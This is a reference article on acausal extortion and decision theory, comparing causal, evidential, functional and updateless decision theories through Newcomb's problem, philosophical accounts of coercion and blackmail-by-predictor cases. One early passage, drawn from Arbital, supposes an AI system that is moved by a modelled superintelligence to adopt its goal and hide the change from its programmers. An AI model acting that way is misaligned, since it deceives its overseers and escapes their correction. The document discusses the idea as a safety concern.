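# Acausal extortion and decision procedures that resist threats

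## Decision theories, predictors and threats made without contact

Acausal extortion is an attempt to influence an agent through a threat that the agent learns of only by reasoning about whoever makes it. The target works out that some distant, future or merely possible agent would harm it unless it behaved in a certain way, and it changes its behaviour for that reason. The extortion is called "acausal" because no signal or physical influence passes between the two. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent is anything with preferences and options, such as a person, a government or a computer program. Much of the discussion began around 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog whose contributors were trying to design decision procedures for agents that can predict one another.

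### From a spoken threat to a silent one

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on one of those procedures, gives an example of an ordinary threat. Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Alice, the threatener, plans to leave Bob, the target, below a baseline, roughly how he would otherwise have fared, unless he does what she demands. Using such a plan to gain something, such as a ransom, is extortion. Alice only wants to keep what she has, but her threat works in the same way.

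Bob steals a small amount anyway. Alice must now decide on execution, which means carrying out a threat after the target has refused. Hunting Bob down takes effort and does not undo the theft. If Bob could foresee that she would let it go, her threat gave him no reason not to steal. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of what makes extortion easier or harder, points out that extortion therefore needs some credible commitment to execution.

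Suppose Alice sends no message, but Bob knows her well enough to tell what she would do to a thief. He leaves her money alone, just as he would if she had told him. Ordinary causes still connect them, because Bob learned about Alice by watching her. But even if no signal from Alice could ever reach Bob, or if she were born only after his death, he could still reason about what a person like her would do.

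Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a case in which no message is sent and the whole exchange takes place in the target's own reasoning. An AI system models a distant mind that is much more capable than any human and wants only paperclips. The system concludes that this mind would do something very bad unless the system adopted the same goal and hid the change from its programmers.

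### What must hold before such a threat can move anyone

In a threat made without contact, the target and the threatener must each model the other and act on that model. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a page mainly about a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to create it, gives a simple example. Two programs exist at different times, and each knows the other's source code. The later program does things the earlier one likes if the earlier one left it a large sum of money, and things the earlier one dislikes if not. The earlier program can see this in the code, so if it is certain that the later program will run, it seems to have a reason to pay.

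The threat fails if any of the conditions is not met. If the earlier program cannot read the later one's code, it has nothing to respond to, and Arbital accordingly counts an agent as safe from this danger to the extent that it cannot model a dangerous mind. If the later program has no information about how the earlier one decides, it has no reason to expect that a policy of punishing non-payers will get it paid. If the earlier program would keep its money whatever it read, punishing it would use resources and bring in nothing.

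The threatener may also be bluffing, because its best outcome is for the target to believe the threat and comply without the threatener spending any resources on punishment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made this point in a 2014 discussion that the page reproduces. A target therefore needs very detailed knowledge of the threatener to have reason to believe that it would carry out the punishment. LessWrong concludes that such a threat requires a great deal of shared information and trust, and that there is no sign of either between living people and a hypothetical future AI.

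Mutual knowledge of this depth is easier to arrange among computer programs. Game theorists study programs that read one another's source code, or simulate one another, before choosing a move. Caspar Oesterheld discusses his work on such games in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *49* (2026). An advanced AI system, by contrast, might predict a human perfectly while remaining opaque to that human. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that this favours the human, because the weaker predictor can commit itself first, and the stronger one can verify the commitment and must work around it. The analysis leaves open whether better prediction on both sides would help threateners or their targets.

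### Influence without a signal

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe to explain in what sense one agent can influence another when nothing travels between them. Someone who sees one calculator add 6,288 and 1,048 and display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other displays the same result for the same sum. Neither calculator acts on the other, but both displays depend on the same arithmetic, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. A coincidental match does not qualify. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

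A predictor is an agent that forecasts another agent's choice and acts on the forecast. It uses a model of how the other agent decides, which may be a simulation or some notes on paper. The forecast matches the agent's choice to the extent that the model is accurate, so an imperfect model weakens the match but doesn't eliminate it. The decision theories below differ mainly on whether an agent should take this kind of dependence between its choice and the forecast into account when it chooses.

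### Expected utility, priors and policies

All of these theories share a rule: list the possible outcomes of an option, multiply the value of each by its probability, add up the products, and pick the option with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an act *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \text{ if } a)\, U(o_j)$$

where the *o*'s are the possible outcomes and *U* is the value the agent places on each.

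The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it. The probabilities used to evaluate an act must therefore depend on the act. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether that dependence has to be causal.

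A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to possible worlds before it observes anything. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might observe. An agent that judges policies may act differently from one that judges individual acts. Suppose a theft costs Alice $100 and retaliating costs her a further $500. Bob has a 1% chance of stealing from someone who would retaliate, and a 50% chance of stealing from someone who would let it go. The policy of retaliating then has an expected cost of $6 (1% of $600), and the policy of letting it go has an expected cost of $50. But once Bob has stolen, the act of retaliating just costs her another $500.

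### Four theories in front of two boxes

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put $1,000,000 in B if it predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

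| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Taking box A cannot change what is already in box B, so the agent treats the probability *p* that B is full as fixed. Taking only B is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left B empty, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

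Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, given that it chooses that act. Given that it takes only B, the probability that the box is full is 99%, so that act is worth $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, the probability falls to 1%, so that act is worth 1% of $1,001,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or $11,000. The agent therefore takes only B and will most likely find the million there.

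Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), in which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts it, including in the predictor's model. If the procedure returns "only B", the agent takes only B, and there is a 99% probability that the predictor has filled it. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both boxes, so the agent again takes only B.

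EDT and FDT reach the same totals here for different reasons, and in other cases they can recommend different actions. Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal cancer. On the standard reading, an agent that follows EDT gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. (Some versions of EDT avoid this result.) An agent that follows FDT smokes, as does one that follows CDT. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on what the agent decides.

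To weigh an option it will not choose, an FDT agent must imagine its decision procedure returning an output that it logically cannot return. This is like asking what else would be true if 6,288 and 1,048 did not add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general method for doing this. Their calculations assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on its procedure.

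*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) came earlier. Wei Dai sketched it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where he asked what would follow, in every program that calls an agent's code or some logical equivalent of it, if that code returned one output and not another. In its later form UDT instructs an agent to choose the policy that looked best before any observation, and to follow it afterwards. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure out. For every policy *f*, the agent computes

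$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\, U(E)$$

where *E* runs over the possible histories of the world and *M* is the probability of each history if the agent follows *f*. It does this once, without reference to any input. When an observation comes in, the agent merely looks up what the best policy prescribes for it.

Dai switched to choosing whole policies after he found that an agent using the original version of his theory could fail to coordinate with copies of itself. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, picks differently. The agent can end up picking $10 if it chooses separately for each result, but it always picks $20 if it chooses one rule for both.

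In the version of Newcomb's problem described so far, the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of box B, so it has only two policies to compare, and UDT gives the familiar values of $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both boxes. UDT differs from EDT when box B is also transparent and the predictor fills it if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. Under CDT and EDT, an agent that sees two full boxes takes both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Under UDT, the agent compares policies from its position before it looked. If it would take both boxes whenever B was empty, a policy of leaving the $1,000 when B is full is worth $990,010 and a policy of always taking both is worth $11,000, so it leaves the $1,000. FDT gives the same result, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the formal version they prefer also ranges over policies.

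Many philosophers think leaving that money is plainly a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing FDT, gives the standard view that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a decision procedure should be judged by how well the agents who use it fare. The disagreement matters for extortion because a target that has already noticed a threat is in a similar position: it knows the bad news and must decide whether to keep its policy or abandon it.

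### Threats among agents that predict one another

The threatener's decision theory matters too. In the example of the two programs that run at different times, a later program that followed CDT would regard the earlier one's decision as beyond its influence and would not bother to punish it. The earlier program could see this in the later one's code and keep its money. A later program that follows UDT may find that a policy of punishing benefits it. According to LessWrong, the earlier program models the later one accurately and so in effect contains a copy of its code, which lets the later program treat the two decisions as linked.

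The same link can also support cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares place two agents who reason identically in separate rooms. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both defect under CDT, while both cooperate under FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a journal paper on FDT, explains that an agent that controls what its own algorithm does also controls what its twin's does, because the two are the same algorithm. Cooperation of this kind between agents that never meet is called acausal trade. An agent capable of it considers what distant agents would do in response to its choices, which is also what a threatener needs it to do.

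The rest of this reference covers two questions: which decision procedures refuse extortion and still trade, and how much the danger matters. Opinions on the second differ widely. Arbital's entry recommends designing the first advanced AI systems so that they do not think about alien minds at all. A commenter on the same page found the concern unconvincing and warned that researchers who press such weak worries will make it harder for anyone to raise stronger ones.

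## What makes a proposal a threat and not an offer

An agent that wants to refuse threats and still trade must be able to tell a threat from an offer. The wording of a proposal is little help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber in an alley or from a pharmaceutical company with a life-saving drug. In both cases the listener gets what she wants only if she pays. The cases differ in how she would have fared without the proposal, and philosophers disagree about how to work that out.

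### Nozick's baseline and its rivals

Most later work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the encyclopedia's simplified version of his definition, A coerces B out of an act if A, aiming to prevent the act, credibly tells B that A will attach a bad consequence to it, and B refrains partly to avoid that consequence. Acausal extortion does not fit this definition, because the threatener tells the target nothing. The definition also covers only threats that succeed, whereas a policy of refusal concerns threats that the target turns down. Nozick's way of separating threats from offers still works without the requirements that the threatener communicate the threat and that the target give in.

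Every proposal describes what will happen if the target agrees and what will happen if it refuses. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse for it than the baseline, and an offer otherwise. A robber who will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables is threatening her, because people who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt. A travel agent who will provide no holiday if the customer doesn't pay is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays. A proposal that combines a reward for agreeing with a penalty for refusing counts as a threat, because the penalty leaves the target below the baseline.

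Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". All three adjectives can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since a slave who refuses is no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the target prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

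Michael Gorr argued that if the target's preferences decide whether a proposal is a threat in disputed cases, they should decide it in every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, so by that standard a company that cuts off people who don't pay is threatening them. An agent that refused all threats and set its baseline by its own wishes would refuse most ordinary trade.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion the encyclopedia treats as the current standard, defines a threat by what others owe the target. A proposer makes a threat if it indicates that it will leave the target worse off than the target ought to be, which often means violating the target's rights. (For the threat to count as coercion, the target must also have no reasonable choice but to give in.)

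Wertheimer did not think that one baseline serves every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a lecture handout on his work, sets out three tests he considered and applies them to a man who proposes to rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. Suppose drowning is worth 0 to the swimmer, a free rescue 100 and a $10,000 rescue 90.

- Under the statistical test, the baseline is what would normally happen without the proposer. The swimmer would drown, so her baseline is 0. Refusing leaves her no worse off than that, and the proposal is an offer.
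- Under the moral test, the baseline is what others owe her. If the man has a duty to rescue her, her baseline is 100. His plan to let her drown unless she pays leaves her far below it, and the proposal is a threat.
- Under the phenomenological test, what matters is how the proposal looks to her. If she had given herself up for lost, she will see an offer. If she had taken the approaching boat for a rescue, she may well see a threat.

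The moral test gives a clear answer only when it is clear what morality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raises the possibility that refusing an easy rescue violates nobody's rights. If so, a proposal to rescue someone only for an exorbitant fee would not be a threat.

Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as a baseline. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout on his account, he gave the example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead asked what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. He made an exception for a proposer who has the target in his power. If the target depends on the proposer for something essential, proposing to withhold it unless the target pays an improper price can also be a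 threat.

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. A companion handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives the example of an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to influence the vote. It is a warning if the employer would close anyway and just wants the workers to know. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. On Nozick's view this is still a warning, because the wish to influence the workers explains the announcement but not the closure.

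### Armstrong's game tree

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, represents extortion as a game in which the two sides take turns. The threatener moves first and either leaves the default alone or makes a threat. If it makes a threat, the target either surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the threatener either executes the threat or backs down. Armstrong calls this extortion when the payoffs meet these conditions:

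- Surrender is the best outcome for the threatener. Otherwise the threat would have no point.
- Surrender is worse for the target than the default.
- Execution is worse for the threatener than backing down, and also worse than the default.
- Execution is worse for the target than the default.

The following payoffs meet all of them. The threatener demands $100 and spends $5 to make the threat. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener another $45 and do $400 of damage to the target.

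| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| Target surrenders | +95 | −100 |
| Target resists, threatener executes | −50 | −400 |
| Target resists, threatener backs down | −5 | 0 |

The target has a reason to pay only if execution would be worse for it than surrender, which Armstrong's conditions do not require. In this example, execution costs the target $400 and surrender costs it $100, so paying has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of execution is above 25%. But once the target has resisted, the threatener loses $50 by executing the threat and only $5 by backing down, so, like Alice after the theft, it needs a credible commitment to execute.

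Armstrong uses the word "threat" loosely enough to include a trader who says he will walk away from a deal. The last condition is meant to separate such traders from extorters, because a buyer is normally no worse off when the seller walks away than if they had never met. Whether it succeeds depends on what one takes as the default.

Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 to a buyer and $50 to its seller, similar ones sell for $60, and the seller demands $80. If the default (the "disagreement point" of bargaining theory) is no sale, this is trade, because the buyer gains $20 by agreeing and loses nothing by refusing. If the default is a sale at $60, the same demand meets all of Armstrong's conditions and is extortion. The buyer would have gained $40 by default, but now she gains $20 if she agrees and nothing if the seller walks away. The seller gains $30 if she agrees, $10 at the usual price and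 nothing if he walks away.

Armstrong sees this as the main reason people find extortion hard to identify in practice. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that a country could station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a dispute over a pay cut, the union's default is the pay that workers have long received, while management's is a profitable company. Negotiators also try to move the default, for example by saying that they personally have no objection to the terms but cannot answer for their army once it arrives.

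He concludes that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, since people can adjust to a default once they know it. This is less useful to agents who never communicate, because they would have to arrive at the same default separately.

### The incentive test

A comment in the discussion of *implicit extortion*, a post about extortion that needs no stated threat, proposes a way to draw the line without asking what is normal. If other people expect an agent to pay extorters, the agent is worse off for it. If they expect it to pay trading partners, it is better off. The comment suggests that one could take this as the definition. In symbols, a proposal is extortion if

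$$V(\text{expected to pay}) < V(\text{expected to refuse})$$

where *V* is how well the target fares overall, given what others expect it to do when they make proposals of that type. If the inequality runs the other way, the proposal is trade.

With the payoffs in the table, the demand is extortion because the target does worse if the threatener expects it to pay. It then receives the threat and loses $100, whereas a target expected to refuse stays at the default and loses nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* regards extortion and bargaining as having the same basic payoff structure, but gives a similar reason for treating them differently. Giving in encourages others to extort the target, while a successful bargain encourages others to trade with it.

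Another participant in the discussion objected that nobody pays without expecting to be better off than if they refused. The commenter asked how to classify a demand for $5 in return for a hamburger, a demand for $60 to keep a lock off someone's storage unit, and a café where regular customers who don't tip get a slightly worse latte. The incentive test easily classifies the first two, because being known to pay for hamburgers gets a person hamburgers, while being known to pay to keep locks off gets her locks. In the café, tipping is trade if staff make better coffee than they otherwise would for customers who tip, and extortion if they make worse coffee than they otherwise would in order to get tips.

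Threats also differ from natural hazards. Someone makes a threat because they expect the target to respond to it. Rain falls whether or not people carry umbrellas, so carrying one does not encourage more rain.

The test doesn't require deciding what is normal or what others owe the target, but it still compares the target's situation with an alternative, which is now a prediction of what others would do if they expected the target to refuse. This alternative is better for an agent choosing a policy, because a policy of refusal would bring it about. But the prediction can be hard to make, and the same comment concedes that defining such alternatives is subtle.

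The agent must also decide which kind of refusal to compare paying with. Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 to a buyer. A buyer who pays $80 is $20 better off than one who will never pay for a bicycle. But a buyer known to refuse any price above $60 may get it for $60 and be $40 better off. The demand for $80 is trade by the first comparison and extortion by the second. The test identifies harm that someone threatens only because the target might pay, but it does not determine what share of the gains from a trade the target should insist on.

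### A photographer, a flatmate and a noisy neighbour

Armstrong describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the pictures back to them. Under the baseline account, whether this is a threat or an offer depends on which baseline is used. If he normally publishes his street photographs, publication is the baseline and he is offering to suppress a picture for a fee. If the baseline is instead the couple's right to privacy, he is threatening to violate it. With the game tree, the answer depends on where the game begins, because publication leaves the couple worse off than they were before he took the picture, but no worse off than they were when he had it and was about to publish it.

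Suppose a photographer catches a couple having an affair and offers to keep the picture private for a fee. Under the incentive test, whether this is trade or extortion depends on why he was there. If he was photographing someone else, caught the couple by accident and would have published the picture even if he couldn't sell his silence, the sale is trade. A reputation for paying then helps the couple, because it lets them buy his silence. The sale is extortion if he waits in places where affairs happen because couples pay, since the payments bring him there.

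Armstrong adds a version in which no photographer plans anything, but those who don't happen to work near such places go out of business. The couples' payments still determine which photographers are there. By the incentive test this is extortion, although Nozick's condition about the threatener's reasons might not be met. If photographers can't tell in advance who will pay, one couple's refusal hardly changes where photographers work, so refusal protects couples only if many of them refuse.

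Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, care equally about having a clean flat. Ana has always done all the chores, but now she says she will stop unless Ben does half. If she stopped, Ben would be worse off than usual, so by the statistical baseline she is threatening him. By the moral baseline she probably is not, since Ben has no right to have her do all the cleaning.

Under both the game tree and the incentive test, the answer depends on whether Ana would rather live in a dirty flat than go on as before. If she would not, the strike would hurt her too, and its only purpose is to change what Ben does. All of Armstrong's conditions can then hold. Her demand is also extortion by the incentive test, because she would have kept cleaning if Ben were known never to do chores. If she prefers the dirty flat, she will stop cleaning whatever Ben says, and her announcement is closer to a warning. Ben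 then gains from being someone who agrees to share the chores.

So a fair demand can count as extortion. Armstrong accepts this, and says that many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default. An agent that used either account to decide what to refuse would sometimes refuse to give people what it owes them. Wertheimer's baseline avoids this, but only if the agent already knows what it owes to whom.

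A threatener can also try to make a threat count as an offer by making the harmful act part of its normal conduct. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music every night for a month and then proposes to stop for $10 a night. The noise is now usual and expected, so his proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline. It is also an offer in the game tree if the default is the situation after that month, because refusing only means that the music continues. By the moral baseline, it is still a threat as long as the people next door have a right to quiet.

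David Zimmerman's proposed baseline for such cases is how the recipient would have fared without the proposer's interference. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain it, an employer prevents anyone from building the boats that would let a destitute person leave an island, then offers that person starvation wages. Zimmerman would compare the offer with how the person would have fared if the employer had not interfered. By the same reasoning, the people next door should compare the neighbour's proposal with the quiet nights they had before.

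The incentive test, which depends on why the neighbour started playing music, leads to a similar conclusion. If he plays only because people pay him to stop, he would never have started among people known to refuse, and his proposal is extortion. If he plays because he loves loud music, he would play it anyway, and paying him $10 buys quiet that refusing would not.

The harder case is a neighbour who trained himself to love loud music because he expected to be paid for stopping. He will now keep playing even if everyone refuses to pay, so paying him looks like trade. But it looks like extortion when viewed from the point at which he chose his tastes, because he would not have acquired them among people who never pay. To discourage him, a policy of refusal has to apply from that earlier point, so the target needs to know how he came to have his preferences, which can be difficult to find out.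 *Implicit extortion* gives the example of a company that faces a smear campaign whenever it tries to change its product and may be unable to tell the campaign from genuine customer complaints.

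## Blackmail by a predictor: what each decision theory does

Refusing to pay deters a threatener only if she expects the refusal before she makes the threat. In the published cases of mechanical, counterfactual, retro and XOR blackmail, she can predict how the target will respond. Her prediction is perfect in the simplest versions, while others allow for rare errors. The target receives a letter or message in every case, so none of these threats is made without contact. But the threatener decides whether to approach the target before the target answers, so the answer can affect her decision only through her model of how the target reasons.

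### Mechanical blackmail

In the case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a threatener has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that sends the target a letter, then publishes the information online unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She wants the money but not the scandal, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay on receiving the letter.

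The program spares her the problem that Alice had after the theft, because execution follows automatically from a refusal. The outcome depends on what the target would do if a letter came:

| Target's response to a letter | Letter sent? | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Refuse | No | $0 | $0 |

If she sent the letter and the target refused, each would lose $1,000,000, but this never happens when the predictor is perfect. The demand is extortion by the incentive test because a target expected to pay ends up $1,000 worse off than one expected to refuse.

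Suppose the letter has arrived. A target that follows CDT treats the running program as a fact that its choice cannot alter, and compares

$$EU(\text{pay}) = -\$1{,}000 \qquad EU(\text{refuse}) = -\$1{,}000{,}000$$

It pays. A target that follows EDT asks what it should expect given that the letter has come and it pays, and given that the letter has come and it refuses. It gets the same two figures and also pays. (Strictly, the second figure is undefined for EDT if the predictor is perfect, because refusing after a letter has a probability of zero. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent leaves acts of probability zero out of consideration, so paying is the only option left.)

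Before the threatener makes her prediction, each target would pay for a device that bound it to refuse. It would pay up to $1,000 if it were certain that she was about to make the prediction. Once the letter has arrived, being bound to refuse would cost the target $999,000.

A target that follows FDT considers what the world would be like under each output its decision procedure could give to the input "a letter has arrived".

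- If the output is "pay", the threatener's model of the target also pays. She starts the program, the letter arrives, and the target loses $1,000.
- If the output is "refuse", her model also refuses. She never starts the program, no letter arrives, and the target loses nothing.

The second world is better by $1,000, so the target refuses. UDT also refuses, because a policy of paying is worth −$1,000 and a policy of refusing is worth $0 either way.

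The $1,000,000 would affect the comparison only if a refuser sometimes received a letter, which can happen when prediction is imperfect. With a perfect predictor, an FDT target refuses to pay even one dollar, however great the threatened harm.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this target does respond to the letter, though it may seem to ignore it. It considers its output for the input "letter" instead of "no letter", but it does not treat the letter's arrival as fixed across the worlds it compares. They add that such a target would not want to switch to CDT in this case, because a procedure that switched would attract letters.

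### Refusing with the letter in hand

Suppose someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out, and they can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks they would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may seldom receive such demands, but this person has received one, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that they will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot build a useful reputation. He also makes the predictor extremely reliable but fallible, because an infallible one would never send the demand to someone who was going to refuse.

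A commenter on the post argued that the objection never applies if the predictor is infallible, because anyone who receives the letter will pay, so no FDT target is ever in a position where a CDT target would do better. Schwarz replied that he had not meant his cases to be deterministic.

With perfect prediction, three statements cannot all be true: the letter has arrived, the prediction was correct, and the target refuses. To evaluate refusing, the target has to suppose that it refuses and give up one of the other two statements. A CDT agent supposes that the letter arrived and the predictor made a mistake, while an FDT agent supposes that the predictor was correct and the letter never came. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that both suppositions contain something impossible, but they prefer FDT's because agents who reason from it don't get letters.

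Schwarz finds this a strange way to evaluate an act. One would normally ask what would happen if the target refused, but in FDT's second hypothetical there is no demand to refuse. He concludes that FDT must be a theory about what would happen if the procedure gave a certain output, not about what would happen if the agent performed a certain act.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill states the same unease as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would lead to, it should choose the act with the best outcome. A target who has received the letter knows that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so by this principle it must pay.

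In his own example, which involves no extortion, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she simulated the agent and predicted that it would take the right box. If she had predicted the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

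An agent that follows FDT takes the left box. A policy of taking the right box always costs $100, while a policy of taking the left box kills the agent once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10<sup>26</sup>. MacAskill considers this recommendation worse than anything that CDT or EDT recommends.

The bomb corresponds to the running program, and the $100 to the demand. But here no threatener gains from the payment, so standing firm might not seem noble. Someone who would refuse to pay in mechanical blackmail but would take the right-hand box needs a reason for treating the two cases differently. FDT does not supply one, because under FDT only the way the prediction depends on the agent's procedure matters in both cases.

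*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT, relies on that dependence. If the agent and the simulation compute the same function, an agent that takes the left box almost always finds it empty. MacAskill's example describes the one case in a trillion trillion in which the box is not empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use a case where many people's intuitions favour their side. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She has no way to collect the money, but she can tell whether the traveller really means to pay. A traveller who follows CDT or EDT would see nothing to gain by paying once in the city, so the driver leaves them to die. She rescues a traveller who follows FDT, because they will pay.

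Guaranteed Payoffs rules out paying the driver, because a traveller who has reached the city knows that paying costs $1,000 and brings nothing. A commenter on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a later critique, therefore compares MacAskill's bomb to this case. The comparison counts somewhat against the critics, but it may not settle much. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that people may favour paying for moral reasons, because keeping the money would betray someone who saved the traveller's life.

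### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept that known refusers receive fewer demands. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But he denies that this makes refusing right for someone who has already received a demand, and he thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear whether they are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures. The distinction matters because a disposition to refuse could be best even if each refusal were a mistake.

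Yudkowsky and Soares reject that separation. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to refuse if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is rational to behave as though one already had. The critics do not accept this step. In what Schwarz describes as the standard view, it pays to be irrational in some situations, and being open to extortion is a familiar example.

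Schwarz and MacAskill reject the premise that the best act is the one recommended by the procedure whose users fare best. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that an agent should judge its options while holding fixed everything it has observed. Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from neutral premises.

Comparing results does not resolve this, because the two sides compare different groups of people. Those who pay do better among people who have received a demand, but those who would refuse do better among everyone a threatener might consider. Yudkowsky and Soares want to compare theories on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what agents do, not on how they decide. Mechanical blackmail seems to qualify, since the threatener cares only whether she will get her money. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz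 replies that a defender of CDT would not call such cases fair, because the outcome also depends on something outside the target's control, here a letter the threatener has already sent.

Schwarz thinks an agent can also be made to resist extortion by keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. If giving in would hurt a target's pride as much as losing $2,000,000, paying the $1,000 would cost it the equivalent of $2,001,000, while refusing would cost $1,000,000. The target would therefore refuse even under CDT, and the threatener would leave it alone. But the same target would pay to prevent a loss of $10,000,000, so a threatener who could do that much damage would still approach it. Another commenter on his post objected that adjusting an agent's goals to correct its choices gives up the distinction between goals and strategies.

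*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests getting past it by treating the disputed choices as something like cooperation with one's past self. A target could then refuse a threat in order to stick to an earlier plan, without claiming that refusing is the best act now available. The author expects this approach to give the same recommendations as FDT in practice, so a threatener would have no more reason to approach such a target than one that followed FDT.

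### Counterfactual and retro blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, it does not matter when or how the threatener learned to predict the target. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two cases that differ in this respect, and the difference separates two ideas that UDT combines.

In *counterfactual blackmail*, the target is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains the system's source code, which is enough to predict its behavior perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release and never activates if the system wires the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

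Once the virus is out, a system that follows CDT pays, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. If it instead chose a policy before observing anything, it would refuse, because a policy of paying loses $100 million and a policy of refusing loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation. Judged before any observation, it therefore cannot do worse than an agent that decides after each one, and in this case it does better.

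A system can choose policies without giving up CDT, by picking the policy with the best causal consequences and then following it. This is enough in counterfactual blackmail because the policy is already part of the code when the researcher reads it, so it is an ordinary cause of the prediction.

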